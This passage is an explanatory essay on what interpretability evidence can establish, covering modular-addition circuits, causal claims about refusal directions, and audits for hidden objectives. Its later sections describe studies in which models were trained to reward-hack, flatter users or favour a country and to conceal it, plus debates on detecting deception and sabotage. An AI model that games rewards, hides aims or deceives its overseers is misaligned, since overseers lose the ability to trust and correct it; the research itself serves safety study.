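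Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Using their account of the algorithm, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of them, but could guarantee nothing for about half. They also found that 45 of the 100 networks departed from the account, for example because some of the units it requires were missing. Networks with one kind of departure had larger weights and higher loss, which suggests that training had stopped short of the best solution. The algorithm therefore describes some networks well and others poorly, even though they all learned the same task.

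Proofs based on the coset account guaranteed only 0 per cent accuracy for every network. This does not refute the account, because a proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves open, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made harsher assumptions than necessary. They also repeated Stander's interventions on a network where the coset account could not be right, and got results in the same direction. In this case, failing the interventions would have been strong evidence against an account, but passing them was only weak evidence for it. The reverse is true of compact proofs. A tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation because it is hard to get from a bad one, while a failed proof is weak evidence against it because the proof may just be clumsy.

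Compact proofs also rank explanations, but they use a specific test of simplicity, in which a better explanation must save computation without weakening the guarantee. They do not rule out all rivals, because another explanation might support an equally fast and tight proof. They are also hard to extend to large networks, because small differences between the real network and the idealised one accumulate, and a proof that assumes the worst about each soon guarantees nothing.

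### One algorithm for every addition network?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) then applied the idea of cosets to the dispute about addition. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out the same plan, which resembles the *Chinese remainder theorem*. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number is therefore 10, the only one below 91 in both lists.

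The two frequencies in the sum 7 + 8 work in a similar way. The first gives its highest scores to 2, 3 and 4, which are neighbours when we count in ones. The second gives its highest scores to 10, 3 and 8, which are neighbours when we count in fives. Only 3 is in both groups. McCracken and colleagues call such groups *approximate cosets* and propose that networks find the answer by combining several of them.

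McCracken and colleagues predict that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of n. For n = 113, their formula implies that six random frequencies have at least a 90 per cent chance of giving the right answer a lead of more than a tenth of its score. Nanda and colleagues had found between three and eight. McCracken and colleagues confirmed the slow growth across many values of n. They also replaced the units in many networks with idealised waves without reducing accuracy, although in networks with attention, later layers needed more complicated waves than the first.

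They observe that a single frequency is enough to do modular addition, but networks rarely learn that solution because it scores the correct answer only slightly higher than the next-best one. If simplicity means having few parts, the simplest explanation of a network trained on this task would usually be wrong.

McCracken and colleagues unify the earlier accounts by describing what they have in common. Their conclusion is safer but less informative, because it doesn't specify how a particular network combines its inputs. They also say the coset findings refute the claim that networks generally use Chughtai's algorithm. This is too strong, because Wu and colleagues found both research teams' observations in the same units.

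In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, several of the same researchers make the bolder claim that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally, and that supposed clock and pizza networks run the same algorithm (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded one network of each kind that Zhong's group had published. In both, the inputs to a group of first-layer units formed a flat disc, as the pizza account predicts, and two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation. The pattern held across hundreds of newly trained networks.

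Their measurements support this less clearly than they suggest. They repeated Zhong's two tests and compared the results for the two kinds of network using a statistic that is 0 when two distributions are identical. It was 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, which they label a "very strong difference". Both kinds also differed so much from a network that simply adds the two vectors that they think neither kind does this. A few units in the supposed clock networks respond partly to a wave in a + b, which is what rotation would produce.

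Whether these networks use the same algorithm also depends on what counts as the same algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose that they all carry out one geometric operation, which takes two points on a circle to the point for their sum, through different intermediate steps. But any network that adds correctly must do this in some form. Méloux and colleagues treat explanations with different algorithms as incompatible, and by that standard the dispute may be about those intermediate steps. The new evidence casts serious doubt on a sharp division between clocks and pizzas in the first layer, but it does not rule out every difference between them.

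### Addition in large language models

There are also rival accounts of how large language models add ordinary numbers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argue that several mid-sized models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by rotation, much as in Nanda's account. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues instead found many units that each follow a rule of thumb, such as responding when the result lies in a certain range. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes parallel pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the size of the answer while another works out the last digit from 6 and 9.

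None of these accounts has refuted the others, and they may conflict less than they seem to. A unit that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 could be a rule of thumb, a readout from a clock with ten positions, or part of the pathway for the last digit. All three studies used models released before 2025, so they are weak evidence about how the strongest models of 2026 add.

The rotation account and the rule-of-thumb account differ over whether the units depend on a shared angle. If the units do, turning that angle by a tenth of a circle should raise the last digit by one in every sum, with 9 becoming 0, whereas independent rules should produce no such uniform change. Finding this change would count heavily against independent rules for the last digit, but would leave open how the model finds the rest of the answer.

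## What an interpretability finding can be claimed to establish

If turning the shared angle raised the last digit of every answer by one, researchers could say that those units help to produce that digit. They could not yet say that the model adds by rotation, or that it has no other way of adding. Each claim requires them to exclude certain rival explanations, and the stronger claims have more rivals.

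Exaggerated claims do more harm when the behaviour concerns safety. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and other people look for *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get round the refusal. Suppose researchers find a direction in a chatbot's activations that is active when the model refuses and inactive when it complies. They might go on to make any of these claims:

| Claim | In the case of refusal | Rivals to exclude |
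|---|---|---|
| A description predicts activations | The direction is active on harmful requests | Chance, or another description that fits the same prompts |
| A component affects the output | Changing the direction changes how often the model refuses | The direction only accompanies refusal, or any change of that size has the same effect |
| A circuit suffices on the tested inputs | Certain parts produce the refusals by themselves | Other parts do much of the work |
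| The network runs this algorithm | The model judges whether a request is harmful, then refuses | Every other algorithm that would pass the same tests |
| No other mechanism exists | Nothing else in the model produces refusals | Any other route to refusal, including one that the test prompts never activate |

A description can predict activations for the wrong reason. If every harmful request in the sample mentions a weapon, "the request mentions a weapon" predicts the activations as well as "the request is harmful" does. A history question about swords would distinguish the two descriptions.

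It is much harder to establish which algorithm the model uses to refuse harmful requests. A model that seems to judge harmfulness in general may instead have a separate trigger for each forbidden topic. Both accounts predict the same refusals on familiar topics. A harmful request on a new topic could distinguish them, but other algorithms may still fit every test result. Even if the proposed algorithm is right, the model might also have a second mechanism that acts only once an answer has begun to turn harmful, which ordinary test prompts would never reveal.

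### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) matches claims to the kind of evidence they need. It uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between three kinds of question about causes, and illustrates it with refusal.

- *Observational:* Do certain activations go together with refusal? If so, researchers can say that refusal is readable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it.
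- *Interventional:* Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? If so, researchers can say that this intervention affects refusal under the conditions they tested. They cannot say that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will extend to new jailbreaks.
- *Counterfactual:* For one particular prompt that jailbroke the model, what change to the activations would have made it refuse? The answer applies to that prompt and need not apply to any other.

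Observation and intervention can give very different numbers. Suppose half of all prompts have a hostile tone, and the model refuses 90 per cent of the hostile prompts and 10 per cent of the polite ones. The direction is active exactly when the tone is hostile, but nothing later in the network uses it. Then

Pr(refusal | active) = 0.9.

Pearl writes "do" for setting something by hand, whatever its value would otherwise have been. Switching on a direction that the network does not use makes no difference, so

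Pr(refusal | do(active)) = 0.5,

which is simply the overall rate of refusal. A probe measures the first quantity. Someone who wants to control refusals needs the second, and no amount of probing will provide it.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for questions about raw activations, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't go back and give the same patient a different treatment. If she describes the change as "the model recognising the danger", she also needs evidence that the activation represents recognition. And she has to decide whether to freeze the rest of the model, which may otherwise compensate for an ablation, as happened in GPT-2. One of the open questions Joshi and colleagues list is when patching gives a true counterfactual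 answer.

### Why the evidence often supports a class of explanations

Even the right kind of evidence may be consistent with several explanations. Joshi and colleagues use the term *equivalence class* for a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart. They give the analogy of two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Which explanations belong to the same class therefore depends on what researchers can do to the network.

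The data can also be too uniform to distinguish rival explanations. If sentiment and topic always change together in a set of texts, no analysis of those texts can show which of the two a direction represents. Similarly, if every harmful request in a study is also hostile, a "harm" direction may represent hostility instead. Testing it on polite requests for dangerous instructions would distinguish the two.

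Another reason is that different sets of features can reconstruct the same activations equally well. Suppose a method converts activations into features and then reconstructs the activations from them. If someone mixes the features in any reversible way and undoes the mixing before the reconstruction, the result is exactly as accurate. So accuracy alone cannot show that feature 12 stands for speech and feature 13 for music, because two blends of speech and music would do just as well. The limit on active features in a sparse autoencoder excludes many blends, but Joshi and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee a unique answer.

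When several explanations of a result remain, as with the origin of life, researchers can still claim what those explanations have in common, for example that a certain layer affects refusal.

Pearl's scheme alone does not cover the last two claims in the table. Joshi and colleagues put proofs of uniqueness at the counterfactual level when they classify published claims. But knowing what would have happened on one prompt does not show that the model has only one mechanism, and elsewhere they rightly treat uniqueness as a separate requirement.

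### What published papers claim

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often the language was stronger than the methods supported. They classed words such as "correlates with" as observational, "affects" as interventional, and "encodes", "computes" and "*the* circuit" as the strongest kind. The wording of 53.5 per cent of the claims could suggest more than the method had shown. This share averaged 64 per cent in papers that looked for circuits and 35 per cent in papers about practical applications.

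These figures measure how readers could interpret the wording, and Joshi and colleagues warn against treating them as evidence that the findings are unreliable. "The circuit" may mean only the one the paper describes. A hedged phrase such as "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". The language model Claude Opus 4.5 made the original classifications, and people checked them for only 12 of the papers. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting cases that rested only on conventional wording, the figure fell to 47 per cent.

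In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) picked ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and the matching of algorithms to networks, and checked whether each stated the assumptions that its causal claims depend on. One coder searched each paper and recorded the evidence for every judgement. None of the papers had a section devoted to these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a successful test as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions, and three more did so with some caveats.

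Lin and Liu argue that "Validation is not identification." If patching a direction makes a model refuse, the size of the effect shows what changed, but concluding that this direction is the mechanism requires further assumptions. One is that the patch did not activate a normally inactive pathway. Another is that the measure captures refusal, which would be false if the researchers counted answers beginning "I can't" as refusals and the model sometimes went on to help.

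Lin and Liu's coding can be harsh. They record no test in the paper by Wang and colleagues that could have shown an assumption to be false. Yet Wang and colleagues searched for cases where their circuit and the whole network behaved differently, and reported a large gap. Lin and Liu also criticise the paper for not engaging with a concern about parallel pathways that Makelov and colleagues raised only later.

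In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers. They again found no section on assumptions, which Lin and Liu treat as their most robust result. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue and year, so they could not have found such a section in the main text. They judged that 19 papers used a successful test in place of stated assumptions under a strict rule for settling disagreements, and 26 under a lenient one. They agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all only 57 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.26. The audits are therefore better evidence that papers commonly substitute successful tests for stated assumptions than of how often they do so.

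Lin and Liu propose a rule modelled on economics, where authors who claim a causal effect normally state what the claim assumes:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. If it claims a cause, name the method that is supposed to identify it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each main assumption, test it, show how the conclusion would change if it were false, or say what result would count against it.
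5. Discuss what remains of the conclusion if the main assumptions fail.

The rule does not eliminate any rival explanation, and Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors could satisfy it with stock phrases. Its main benefit is that readers can identify a rival explanation from each stated assumption. For example, if researchers studying refusal write "we assume the patch opens no inactive pathway", a reader knows which experiment to ask for.

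### Finding a hidden aim and ruling one out

The strongest claim in the table, that no other mechanism exists, is a claim of absence, as is the claim that a model has no hidden aims. Researchers can show that a dangerous mechanism is present by finding just one, but to show that there is none, they need a search that would have found it wherever it was.

People often hope that interpretability will show that a model lacks some flaw. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that jailbreaks can currently be found only by trial. He suggested that if people could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. Even a thousand failed attempts do not prove that a model has no jailbreaks, since a single success would refute that claim.

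In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested how well people can search for a model's hidden objective. They trained a model in *reward hacking*, or getting high scores in ways the scoring was not meant to reward, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

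Marks and colleagues had planted the objective in the model, so they could tell which teams were right. The experiment shows that investigators can uncover an objective that a model has learned to hide. It provides much less evidence about how far to trust an investigation that finds nothing. One of the four teams missed the objective, and with so few teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent.

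As with searches for rival theories, the success rate determines what a failed search is worth. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a hidden aim, and that the search never raises a false alarm. If the search would find such an aim 75 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to

(0.1 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9),

or about 2.7 per cent. If it would find one only 22 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to about 8 per cent.

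Sheshadri and colleagues measured success rates on a larger scale. They gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to admit to it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

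| Investigator's tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that writes varied openings for raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or change activations helped with some models. In one set-up, ordinary conversation revealed a model's bias against regulating AI in 1 run out of 16, and adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8. But the best text-only tools revealed it in 15. On models trained more thoroughly not to confess, tools that used activations did slightly worse on average than conversation alone. In the hardest group, which had learned its behaviour from example conversations before this more thorough training, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent.

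Even these figures overstate what the investigator *knew*, because an investigator with ten guesses can succeed without knowing which guess is right. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads. To claim that a model misbehaves, an investigator must therefore also rule out the rival explanation that the tool itself produced the sign of misbehaviour.

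Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to other models. They planted each behaviour with narrow training, which can leave traces that are unusually easy to read, and their main tests used a single base model. A more capable investigator might also do better. But a developer who searches a real model and finds nothing can at least report how often the same search found planted aims, and of what kinds, which is much more informative than reporting only that it found no evidence of a hidden aim.

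### Can interpretability reliably find deception?

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, no longer believes that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards (*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, 2025). The argument for that view is that a deceptive AI can say whatever its developers want to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. Nanda thinks this argument depends on judging tests of behaviour by a stricter standard than interpretability.

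Current tools for reading activations make errors, partly because networks store many features in overlapping patterns. There is usually no independent record of what a model is "really" thinking to check a reading against. It is also very hard to prove that a network contains no circuit for deception. In his post, Nanda asks, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?", and whether understanding 90 per cent of a model would be enough, or 99, or 99.99.

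A reader replied that anyone who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part and leave out any deception in the rest. This is a clever way to avoid having to search the rest and prove it contains none. But another commenter estimated that existing explanations account for at most 20 to 50 per cent of the small parts of models they address. The proposal also works only if "understanding" means knowing what every retained part does, because an explanation that copies activations nobody has fully interpreted may copy the deception too.

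Someone else argued that developers need only find out whether deception is high and rising or low and falling from one model to the next. That would require a comparison rather than an exhaustive search. But measured deception could fall either because later models deceive less or because they deceive in ways that the old instruments detect less well. Developers would have to retest the instruments on each new model before they could tell which explanation was right.

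Other readers pointed to probes, since one group had reported detecting strategic deception with 95 to 99 per cent accuracy. Nanda answered that he would be "shocked" if probes gave more than 99 per cent confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models. Even when a probe is very accurate, most of its flags will be false if deception is rare enough. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones, about one flagged answer in a hundred is deceptive, so a flag is only a reason to investigate.

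Nanda does not think behavioural tests are reliable enough either. One commenter noted that such tests cannot distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one that gives the same answers in every test, so evidence from inside the model may be indispensable. This is compatible with Nanda's argument, because he recommends using interpretability alongside other methods. He also says he is unsure of his forecast, since large numbers of automated researchers might find methods nobody has thought of yet.

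In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that if developers get the early stages right, "we can be pretty confident this system isn't sabotaging us". This is still a claim that sabotage is absent, but being pretty confident of that requires much less than proving it.

### How high stakes change the standard

How confident a developer needs to be depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Suppose holding back a safe model does 1 unit of harm, while releasing a model with a dangerous aim does 99. If *p* is the probability that the model has such an aim, the expected harm is 99*p* from releasing it and 1 − *p* from holding it back. Holding it back does less expected harm whenever *p* is above 1 per cent.

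The developer should therefore hold the model back even when a dangerous aim is quite unlikely, and release it only when more than 99 per cent sure that it has none. If the possible disaster is worse, releasing the model requires stronger evidence of safety, and holding it back requires weaker evidence of danger. Requiring researchers to rule out every innocent explanation of a warning sign before anyone acts on it would apply the strict standard to the claim that the model is dangerous instead of the claim that it is safe.

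The search that found hidden aims 75 per cent of the time left a probability of 2.7 per cent, which is too high for release by this standard. A second search with the same success rate would lower it to about 0.7 per cent if its misses were independent of the first's. If both searches missed exactly the same aims, the second would not lower it at all. The best argument for looking inside a model, even when tests of behaviour find more, is that a method that often fails can still add a good deal of confidence if it fails on different cases.

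Philosophers can disagree about whether high stakes also change what the developer *knows*. On Lewis's account, high stakes can do so, because we cannot properly ignore even an improbable possibility if a mistake about it would be disastrous. One could equally say that the developer knows as much as before, but that knowing something does not always justify a dangerous gamble on it. On either view, the developer must investigate the possibility before releasing the model.

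Researchers can also act on a finding without knowing which explanation of it is true, if the same action is right under every remaining explanation. Suppose there is good evidence that a model has a hidden aim, but it is unclear whether faulty data or faulty scoring during training caused it. The developer should hold the model back either way, and the cause matters only when someone tries to repair the model.

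By December 2025 Nanda's team had moved away from trying to understand models completely. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he explained that the team now judges its methods by their success on measurable tasks connected to safety goals. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations for that success under which the method would fail at the goal. For example, a method that increases refusals on test prompts might work by making the model refuse hostile language, in which case it would not stop a criminal who asks politely.

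Joshi and colleagues suggest asking how finely each task requires researchers to separate concepts. A representation that blends harm with hostility may be good enough for sorting requests a model will refuse from those it will answer, as long as the two go together in practice. Steering requires a group of related concepts that researchers can change without disturbing others. Editing a single piece of knowledge is the most demanding, because researchers have to find what represents that item alone.
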